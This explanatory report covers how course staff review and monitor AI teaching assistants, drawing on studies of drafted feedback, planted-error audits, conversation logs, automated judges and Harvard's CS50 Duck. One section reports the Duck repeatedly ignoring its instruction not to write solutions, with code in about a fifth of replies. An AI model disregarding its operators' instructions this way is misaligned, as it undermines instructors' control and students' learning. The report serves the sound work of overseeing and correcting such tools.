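Staff make mistakes too, and an AI draft can reveal them. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied an upper-level machine learning course at a private US university. Written comments on homework were optional. Eleven teaching assistants graded the answers, pressing "Done Grading" after each one. For a random half of the 2,828 answers, they then saw a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

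After seeing the draft, the teaching assistants said they would have given a lower grade in 3.9% of cases, or about 55 of 1,410. One compared the drafts to an attention check that caught small errors in long answers. Another went back several times and found that the draft was right about an error they had missed. However, the 3.9% is self-reported, and nobody checked the 55 cases. Persuasive but mistaken drafts would also have raised the figure, which excludes errors that both the person and the AI missed.

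Drafts made staff 10.8 percentage points more likely to write a comment and added about 11 seconds of work per answer. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which one came from the group with drafts. They preferred that group's comment in 65 pairs and the other group's in four, and reported no hallucinations in either group's comments. This is the best evidence here that reviewers can keep AI errors away from students, although finding no hallucinations in 105 comments is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

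Staff used the drafts less as the term went on, in 60% of the comments they wrote on the first homework and 34% on the fourth. One teaching assistant stopped reading them near the end of term to get the grading done. This did little harm, because a draft that a teaching assistant ignored was not sent. On a forum where staff have to clear a queue of drafts, the equivalent shortcut is to approve them unread.

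### What differed between the three courses

| | Programming lab | Economics essays | Machine learning homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Students waiting during a graded lab | Nobody waiting live | Nobody waiting live |
| Easiest response to a draft | Approve it | Leave the comment box empty | Send no comment |
| Did staff judge the work first? | Not required | Not required, but they said they did | Required |
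| Effect on staff time | Slower with Socratic drafts | No clear difference | About 11 seconds more per answer |
| Effect on students | Slower progress, similar scores | Better revisions, similar quiz results | More comments, rated equally useful |

Approval was easiest in the course with the clearest signs of over-reliance, but that course also had the most time pressure and by far the fewest reviewed drafts, so the studies can't separate these causes. The economics staff were also unusually well prepared. All had earned an A or A+ in the course and completed a semester of training in giving feedback.

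The economics instructors had also rewritten their marking scheme so that the AI could apply it. For example, "perform a thorough welfare analysis" became an instruction to explain why a particular loss exists and mention that it is large. Staff overruled the AI 4.7 times per first draft on the first assignment and only 0.7 times on the second, which the researchers attribute to the clearer scheme. Growing complacency is unlikely to explain the drop, because the staff who used the AI on the second assignment had not used it on the first. They may still have been less careful than the first group. Separate expert results for each assignment would help settle this, but the researchers don't give them.

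### Where the remedies come from

Most proposals for keeping reviewers alert are sensible guesses. The table shows which of them course staff have used and where the others come from.

| Remedy | Used with course staff? | Evidence that it reduces missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the draft | Yes, for grading | One experiment with students |
| Pre-select nothing | Yes, for comments in FeedbackWriter | No separate test |
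| Show sources beside claims | Yes, as highlighted sentences in FeedbackWriter | No separate test |
| Mark doubtful passages | No, only proposed | None from courses |
| Plant known errors | No, borrowed from airport security | None from courses |
| Limit the workload | No, borrowed from transport | Indirect, from one teaching assistant's account |

### Answering before seeing the draft

The machine learning course made staff grade before seeing the draft, but no group saw the draft first, so we can't tell whether the order helped. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in an online graduate course in data manipulation at the University of Michigan. The 97 participants were students who wrote hints for someone else's faulty code, much as staff do on a programming forum. One group worked alone, another could open a hint from GPT-4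 at any time, and a third wrote a hint before seeing GPT-4's, then revised their own. The AI hints varied in quality by design.

About 45% of the hints from students working alone identified none of the mistakes in the code, compared with 25% from students with AI on demand and 12.5% from students who wrote first. On a combined score for finding mistakes and leaving out irrelevant material, those who wrote first did significantly better than those working alone. Their lead over the on-demand group, the most relevant comparison for staff deciding when to open a draft, wasn't significant.

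Writing first also didn't protect students from the AI's errors. Both groups that used AI struggled to find mistakes the AI had missed, including trivial ones such as rounding an answer when the instructions said not to. One student removed a correct fix from their original hint, possibly because the AI hadn't mentioned it.

In the first week, the median student who wrote first spent 28 minutes on the task, compared with 11 or 12 in the other groups, although the gap shrank to about three minutes in the second week. Staff who write a full answer first will have little use for a draft. A quicker option would be for staff to type one line, such as "the loop never updates the counter", before the software reveals the draft. If the problem in the draft is different, the reviewer has a reason to look again. Nobody has tested this option with staff. It makes most sense for questions where a wrong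 answer could lose a student marks.

### Empty boxes and visible sources

FeedbackWriter left its comment boxes empty to discourage over-reliance, but it filled in its judgements for staff to correct. The teaching assistants kept 88.7% of those judgements, while 51.3% of their comments came from the AI. Judging and commenting are different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the defaults caused the gap. Still, an empty box adds only one click for the reviewer and prevents a draft from going out by accident, though a reviewer can still insert a draft without reading it.

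The highlighted sentences helped staff see why the AI had reached a judgement they disagreed with. A forum answer could similarly show the relevant passage from the course materials beside each claim, so that a reviewer could quickly spot a wrong deadline. Sources help less with errors of reasoning, as in Shapiro and Lindemann's test. Highlights also show only the text that the AI used, so a reviewer who reads nothing else will miss any exception the AI overlooked further down the page.

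### Marking doubtful passages

Lu and colleagues suggest showing staff how often other staff have agreed with the AI on each item of the marking scheme, so they can focus on the items it often gets wrong. This record is probably more useful than the AI's own confidence, which was too high in the marking study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues. But if staff stop checking an item, they also stop overruling the AI on it, and the record starts to make the AI look reliable on that item. Rereading a random sample of approved drafts would expose this problem.

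Marks could also make reviewers careless about unmarked passages. Suppose the marks cover 70% of errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the marked errors but only 20% of the others. They would catch 69% overall, slightly less than a reviewer who reads every passage with equal care and catches 70%. A course that introduces marks should therefore measure how many unmarked errors reviewers miss.

### Planted errors and workload limits

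Airport baggage screeners see computer-generated images of weapons among the real bags, to test their attention. A course could test its reviewers the same way by mixing in drafts already known to be wrong. Real errors from the course's accuracy test would be best, since invented ones may be easier to spot. Planting 20 such drafts among 600 would add about an hour of review, at three minutes each.

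The results would also give an estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 16 of the 20 planted errors (80%) and also find 24 real ones, the estimated number of real errors is 24 / 0.8, or 30, so about six reached students. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 58% to 92%, so reviewers may have missed between about two and 17 real errors. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The software must block every planted draft from reaching students, so the method suits only courses where reviewers check drafts before release. Staff should know in advance that some drafts will contain planted errors.

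Airlines and road haulage firms limit working hours because tired people make dangerous mistakes. There is little evidence for a similar limit in courses beyond the teaching assistant who stopped reading drafts late in the term. A course that sets a limit also needs a plan for the drafts left over. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each draft can check 20 in an hour. The EPFL calculus forum received about 33 questions a day before exams, so a one-hour limit would leave about 13 for a colleague. If there is no colleague, those answers should wait or go out with a label saying that nobody has checked them. Either is better than approving them unread, because students take approval to mean that a person has checked the answer.

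## Monitoring conversations and correcting the assistant during the course

Reviewers see one answer at a time, so they could approve thirty good explanations of the same exercise without asking why so many students needed help with it. Records of all the conversations can show such patterns, and they include answers that nobody reviewed, rated or complained about. The evidence on using these records comes from large online courses, Harvard's CS50 (taught both on campus and online), and school and campus classrooms.

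### What the logs can reveal

If forty students ask what part (b) of an exercise means, the wording is probably at fault, and rewriting it will help more than answering another student. To find such problems, staff should count the students who ask rather than their messages. On the EPFL calculus forum, Barghorn and colleagues found that the average user had asked 3.7 questions by late November, while one had asked 43. A count of messages could make that student's difficulties look like a problem for the whole class.

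Another 456 of the 610 enrolled students had asked no questions. Some of them presumably needed no help, or read the answers to their classmates' questions. Staff can use assignment records, but not the forum's logs, to tell these students from the ones who were lost. A silent student who hands in good work is probably fine, but one who has missed two assignments may need a message from staff.

Chalkbeat's *AI can help students learn new material, but many aren't using it* describes a study of low-performing pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, who could ask the chatbot Khanmigo for help while working in Khan Academy. They used it on only about a third of the days they worked there, and many of their messages were off-topic or attempts to get the answer, which a count of active users would not have shown.

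Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations in four courses. Instructors had designed the tutors for sustained discussion, but students mainly used them to extract answers. Use of optional tutors clustered around deadlines, while students whose tutor was part of the course copied in assignment questions word for word and asked for solutions. Ratings of whole conversations missed these patterns, which appeared only in turn-by-turn analysis. Pasting in a question is also the quickest way to tell the tutor what the exercise is, so it isn't always a bad sign. The student's next message is more informative because it shows whether they tried anything themselves.

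Logs also leave out conversations that happen elsewhere. CS50 forbids students from using outside tools such as ChatGPT for code unless a specific course allows it, but a student who breaks the rule leaves no trace in the course's records. If questions about a hard assignment suddenly drop, students may have understood it, given up, or switched to another chatbot.

### Summaries and dashboards

Few instructors have time to read thousands of messages, so several products group them by topic and list the most common questions. In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) followed 21 school teachers in Washington State who used one such product, Colleague AI, with more than 600 pupils for seven weeks. The teachers used its lists of common questions and misconceptions to decide what to teach again, and rated the feature among the most helpful for understanding what pupils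 needed. The evidence comes from the teachers' own accounts and the platform's logs. The researchers did not observe lessons or connect the reteaching to pupils' work. Four of the nine authors work for the company that makes Colleague AI.

*Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) describes an instructor dashboard for programming exercises in which students put given lines of code in the right order. An instructor in the pilot used its automatically generated slides to go over common mistakes in class. In the main trial, only one of the two instructors used the dashboard. This instructor called the AI's analysis "a starting point" and wanted to look at students' actual attempts before deciding what to do. The instructor also doubted there would be time to go through every student in such a large class, but could see a use for the view of individual students when one asked for help.

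Software that summarizes student conversations can turn three messages into "the class is confused about recursion", so each item in a summary should state how many students it covers and link to a few of their messages. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) tests a design that shows summaries of sessions without the transcripts, partly for privacy. Six instructors gave it an average of 4.5 for usefulness, where 5 meant strong agreement, but one said it was hard to judge the summary without seeing what the student had asked or what the AI had answered. Adding a few excerpts with the names removed would address most of this objection and keep most of the conversation private.

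### Live alerts

Teachers had live alerts about their pupils before today's chatbots existed. In 2018, Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven published an experiment with 286 middle-school pupils in 18 classes that used mathematics tutoring software. In some classes, the teacher wore smart glasses that showed which pupils were struggling or misusing the software. Pupils in those classes learned more than pupils whose teachers had no glasses or had glasses with a simpler display. This is good evidence that learners can benefit when a teacher sees such data, but those teachers were in the room and could quickly walk over to a pupil.

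*ClassAid* (2026) lets instructors monitor and adjust the AI that gives students feedback in programming classes. It alerts the instructor when a student gives three "dislikes" to feedback within one task, and a chart shows how much each student is using the AI. The instructor can open a student's details from the alert or change how the AI behaves for the whole class, for example to encourage more independent thinking.

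In an online course that students take at different hours, an instant alert is of little use if the instructor is asleep. A daily list, sorted by each student's next deadline, would work nearly as well and interrupt the instructor less. Signs of distress would still need the faster route described earlier. An alert based on repeated dislikes could still help online, because it doesn't require the student to ask for a person. Students in the Michigan course escalated few of the hints they disliked, and a rule like ClassAid's might have brought some of the others to the instructor's attention.

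### Do online learners benefit?

One online experiment found that learners did better when their interactions with an AI tutor determined which problem they got next, though an algorithm chose the problems, not staff. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students took a five-month after-school Python course with the same AI tutor. Half of them, chosen at random, worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose each problem based on their answers, how often they revised their code and the quality of their conversations with the tutor.

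The second group did better on the final exam. The researchers estimated that the difference was equivalent to six to nine months of additional schooling, a conversion that the tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, called "not a perfect estimate". The paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed. The result makes it more plausible that conversations contain useful information about what a student should practise, but an instructor with 800 students could not choose every problem for each of them, even with a dashboard.

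The evidence from Coursera is mostly about whether people liked the tool. *Does AI deliver?* (Hudson, Rogers and Kunath, 2026) describes Duke University's trial of Dialogue, an ungraded activity in which learners talk to a chatbot named Coach. Learners pass a series of checkpoints by showing in conversation that they understand the material. In one course they plan a drone mission for environmental research, and in another they try to resolve a philosophical paradox. Duke ran the activity in six existing courses and analysed learner data. Instructors and learners both recommended it, although the paper describes their written comments as more nuanced. Two philosophers later added Dialogue to more courses in a series that has enrolled over half a million people.

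A recommendation doesn't show that anyone learned more. Nor does the finding in *Evaluating AI dialogues in MOOCs* that 79% of 510 surveyed learners in six leadership courses called similar dialogues "very useful". People who abandoned the activity may also have been less likely to fill in a survey.

Checkpoints could make the logs more informative than a survey. If most learners pass the first two checkpoints but a third of those learners stop at the next one, staff know which question to look at. They would still need to read some of the conversations to find out whether the question is unclear, Coach is rejecting good answers, or learners are tired of an ungraded exercise.

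### What Harvard found in ten million messages

CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, offers the most detailed example of staff using logs to correct an assistant. Its chatbot, the CS50 Duck, is supposed to lead students towards an answer without giving it away. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving AI in CS50* that about 211,000 students had used it by mid-November 2024, most through the online version of the course.

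The Duck had instructions not to write solutions for students. The team searched about 10 million messages and found blocks of code in 22% of the Duck's replies and 48% of its conversations. "Here's an example", or a similar phrase, appeared 1.9 million times, often before a full answer. Somebody reading only a few replies might have thought the code was an occasional lapse. Code appeared in 20% of replies with GPT-4 and 25% after the course switched to GPT-4o, so the upgrade seems to have made the Duck worse at following this instruction.

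The team calls the problem "instruction dilution", meaning that the model follows each rule less reliably when the list of rules is long and detailed. That may be right, but the search counted every reply that contained code, so a two-line example of a loop counted the same as a finished assignment. The course also used GPT-4 and GPT-4o at different times, when students may have been asking about different assignments. Someone would have to read a random sample of the replies that contained code to find out how often the Duck gave away solutions.

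### Rejecting answers before students see them

Better instructions alone were not enough. In Harvard Gazette's *Taming the Duck, for starters*, David Malan, who leads CS50, explains that the team also wrote code that evaluates a reply before the student sees it and sometimes rejects it or makes the model try again. He says the problem of unwanted code is "much better now".

The simplest check of this kind would look for a block of code, as the team's search of the logs did. It would run quickly and take little compute, but it would stop the harmless two-line loop and let through a complete solution written out in sentences. A course that uses such checks should also limit retries and offer the student help from a person once the limit is reached. It should log the rejected drafts too. If the rejection rate suddenly doubles, the model or the instructions have probably changed, and staff can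 find out before students complain.

### Limiting the number of questions

Some CS50 students asked the Duck about 200 questions. Malan admits that the team doesn't know exactly where to draw the line, but 200 seemed too many because no human teacher would answer that many before sending a student back to work. The Duck therefore limits questions with "hearts", an idea borrowed from video games. *Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 version, in which each student starts with ten hearts, spends one per question and regains one every three minutes. According to the paper, the limit was also meant to control spending, because the course paid for every request to GPT-4.

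At those settings, a student could ask 30 questions in the first hour and 20 in each hour after that, reaching 200 in nine and a half hours. The hearts therefore do more to prevent rapid guessing than to prevent heavy use over a term. Some students asked for a looser limit. Malan says the team is still adjusting it, and neither of the team's papers tests whether it helps students learn.

A limit also treats every question alike, so it stops both students who paste in error messages without reading them and students who are making steady progress the night before a deadline. Running out of hearts several times on the same exercise is a good sign that the Duck's help isn't working, so the software could then offer help from a person as well as a break.

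### Testing each new version

CS50's early figures show why live results are a poor way to track quality. In summer 2023, a senior staff member outside the development team checked the Duck's 64 answers on the course forum. The Duck correctly answered 22 of the 25 questions about course content and 30 of the 39 about administration. That autumn, staff endorsed only 70 of 180 forum answers (39%).

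The Duck may not have become less accurate. Staff can leave a correct answer unendorsed, and the questions had probably changed. Students asked an average of 1.1 forum questions each in the summer but only 0.28 in the autumn, when everyone could use the private chat. The team suspects that students took easy questions to the chat and used the forum for questions the Duck had already failed to answer. If so, the forum endorsement rate would fall even if the Duck improved.

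Testing both versions on the same questions avoids this problem. In summer 2024, the team chose 50 past questions and had the Duck answer each one once with its existing instructions and once with new ones that told it to ask leading questions. In 1,309 comparisons by 29 current or former teaching fellows (Harvard's teaching assistants), neither version clearly won. On debugging questions, the whole group preferred the old version by 53% to 46%, while those with at least two semesters' experience preferred the new one by 52% to 46%. The fellows explained the split in their comments, writing that the old version gave away too much and that the new one could leave a student with nothing to go on.

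The team then built two more versions using the new instructions. One added four example conversations to the instructions, and the other fine-tuned a small model on 50 such conversations. In autumn 2024, 72 teaching fellows at Harvard and Yale played the student and compared versions in pairs. They preferred the two new versions to the original about 60% of the time. Staff preferences may not match what helps students learn, but the result gave the team a reason to focus later comparisons on the two new versions.

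### How far to trust an automated judge

Comparisons like these take a lot of staff time, so the CS50 team also had GPT-4 choose the better tutor for each of the 50 questions. They ran it ten times and took its most frequent choice. GPT-4 made the same choice in at least eight runs for 44 of the questions, and the team reports that it agreed with people 82% of the time.

That figure is based on lenient scoring. As the paper describes it, the model's choice counted as correct if it matched that of the development team, all the teaching fellows, or the experienced fellows. When these three disagreed, more than one answer could be correct. With 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 69% to 90%. As in the marking study, consistent answers are not necessarily accurate.

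The EPFL results are weaker. OpenAI's o4-mini, which graded the calculus test for Barghorn and colleagues, matched the instructors' ratings in 55.3% of cases on average across correctness, relevance and completeness. It did better on correctness, where it seldom chose the opposite extreme from the instructors, than on relevance and completeness, where it was often one point off.

Even on correctness, the judge passed about six of the 19 wrong answers as fully correct and marked as incorrect about ten answers that the instructors considered fully correct. If a course withheld every answer the judge called incorrect, it would stop at most 13 wrong answers and lose about ten good ones. That would be acceptable if the withheld answers went to a person who could release the good ones within hours, but not if the software deleted them.

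A judge can reasonably be used where its mistakes matter little. It can hold a suspicious answer for staff, put the most doubtful answers at the top of a review queue, or search thousands of old replies for ones that need reading. It should not label an answer as checked, decide that a hint suits a student, or replace staff in choosing between two versions of the assistant. Most of the answers that the EPFL instructor deleted were unsuitable rather than false, and the judge was worst at recognising unsuitable answers.

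A course should not report the number of answers a judge flags as its number of errors, because the judge can flag correct answers and miss wrong ones. Suppose a judge flags 160 of 2,000 answers and staff find that 80 of those answers are wrong. If staff also read 100 of the 1,840 answers the judge passed and find two wrong, the judge probably missed about 37 errors, for a total of about 117. The estimate of 37 is based on only two errors, though, so the number missed could be as low as five or as high as 130.

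### A weekly audit

An audit finds errors that no student reported, provided that the sample is random. A sample of complaints shows what students notice, which is a different thing. Staff should certainly read complaints, disliked answers and very long conversations as well, but they should leave these out when they estimate the error rate. A course could do the following every week:

1. Draw 20 answers at random from everything the assistant sent, whether or not anyone rated them.
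2. Read each one with the student's question, the passages the assistant used and the student's next message, but with ratings and automated scores hidden.
3. Classify any error by its cause, and correct the cause.
4. Put a fixed set of old questions to the assistant again.
5. Find the students who received the wrong answer and tell them.

At three minutes an answer, the reading takes an hour. The next table suggests where to make the correction.

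| What went wrong | What to correct | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The course materials are wrong or contradictory | The materials, with a notice to the whole class | The same question in several wordings |
| The assistant did not find the right passage | The missing document or the search settings | That question, and others on nearby topics |
| It misread a correct passage | The instructions or the model | The full set of old questions |
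| A true answer did not suit the student | The instructions for that type of question | Hints, checks and explanations separately |
| A person should have taken the question | The routing rule | Similar messages mixed with ordinary ones |

Barghorn and colleagues met the calculus instructor at EPFL every week to go through problems on the live forum, and gave the instructor control over the assistant's instructions for each type of question. They did not test whether these changes raised the share of answers that the instructor kept.

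Retesting matters because a correction can break something else, as CS50's leading questions did. A modest set of old questions can be enough. If a change spoils 5% of the assistant's answers, a set of 50 random questions has a 92% chance of including at least one that is affected. Staff should also run the set when the supplier updates the model. As in the first accuracy test, they should keep aside some questions that nobody uses while writing the corrections.

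Staff can find the affected students by searching the logs for answers based on the same passage, since the assistant may have worded the mistake differently each time. The message to students should quote the wrong statement, correct it, and explain what to do if they have already used it in submitted work.

### What a clean sample proves

If staff check 20 random answers a week for 15 weeks and find no errors in the 300, the assistant may still make some. If it were wrong 1% of the time, the chance that all 300 answers were right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample is therefore unlikely at an error rate of 1%, but not so unlikely that staff can rule that rate out. When a large sample of *n* answers contains no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*.

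An error rate of 1% would mean about 20 wrong answers in a course where the assistant sends 2,000. Finding no errors in one week's sample of 20 answers is weak evidence of accuracy, since the error rate could still be as high as 14%. If staff find three errors in 300 checked answers, the rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error, and research on reviewers gives good reason to doubt this. It also assumes that the assistant stays the same throughout the course. If the model changed in week eight, conversations from the first seven weeks provide little evidence about the new model, and the count should start again.

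### Notice, access and retention

Students should know before their first question that staff may read their conversations. When Duke began its Coursera trial, it told learners in a notice, *We Need Learners Like You* (2025), that six courses had a new AI activity and asked them to help evaluate it. A notice for a course assistant should also state who can read the conversations, what they will use them for and when the university deletes them. In the Washington schools, pupils could opt out of using the AI and do a parallel version of the activity. An online course can offer a similar choice by keeping a way for students to ask staff directly.

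Many students use an assistant because they would be uncomfortable asking a person. Even if they accept monitoring, they may stop asking questions or turn to a chatbot that the course can't monitor if they picture the instructor reading every message. The instructor should therefore see the same pseudonyms as for escalated requests. The person who can look up names in an emergency could also do so to tell students about a wrong answer.

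Students can still be identified after their names are removed from a conversation. CS50's software strips personal information from questions before sending them to the language model, which limits what the model's supplier receives. But the course's own system still has to recognise each student, at least to count the "hearts" that limit how many questions they can ask. Details in a message may also identify its writer, such as a mention of a hospital stay when the class has only 30 students.

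Deleting everything quickly would protect privacy best, but staff could not then warn students who received a wrong answer a month earlier. A reasonable compromise is to keep the conversations, and the record of which student had each one, until the deadline for grade appeals, then delete both. Staff could keep the weekly counts and a set of test questions rewritten to remove personal details. The university's legal duties may require a different period, and the notice should state whichever one applies.
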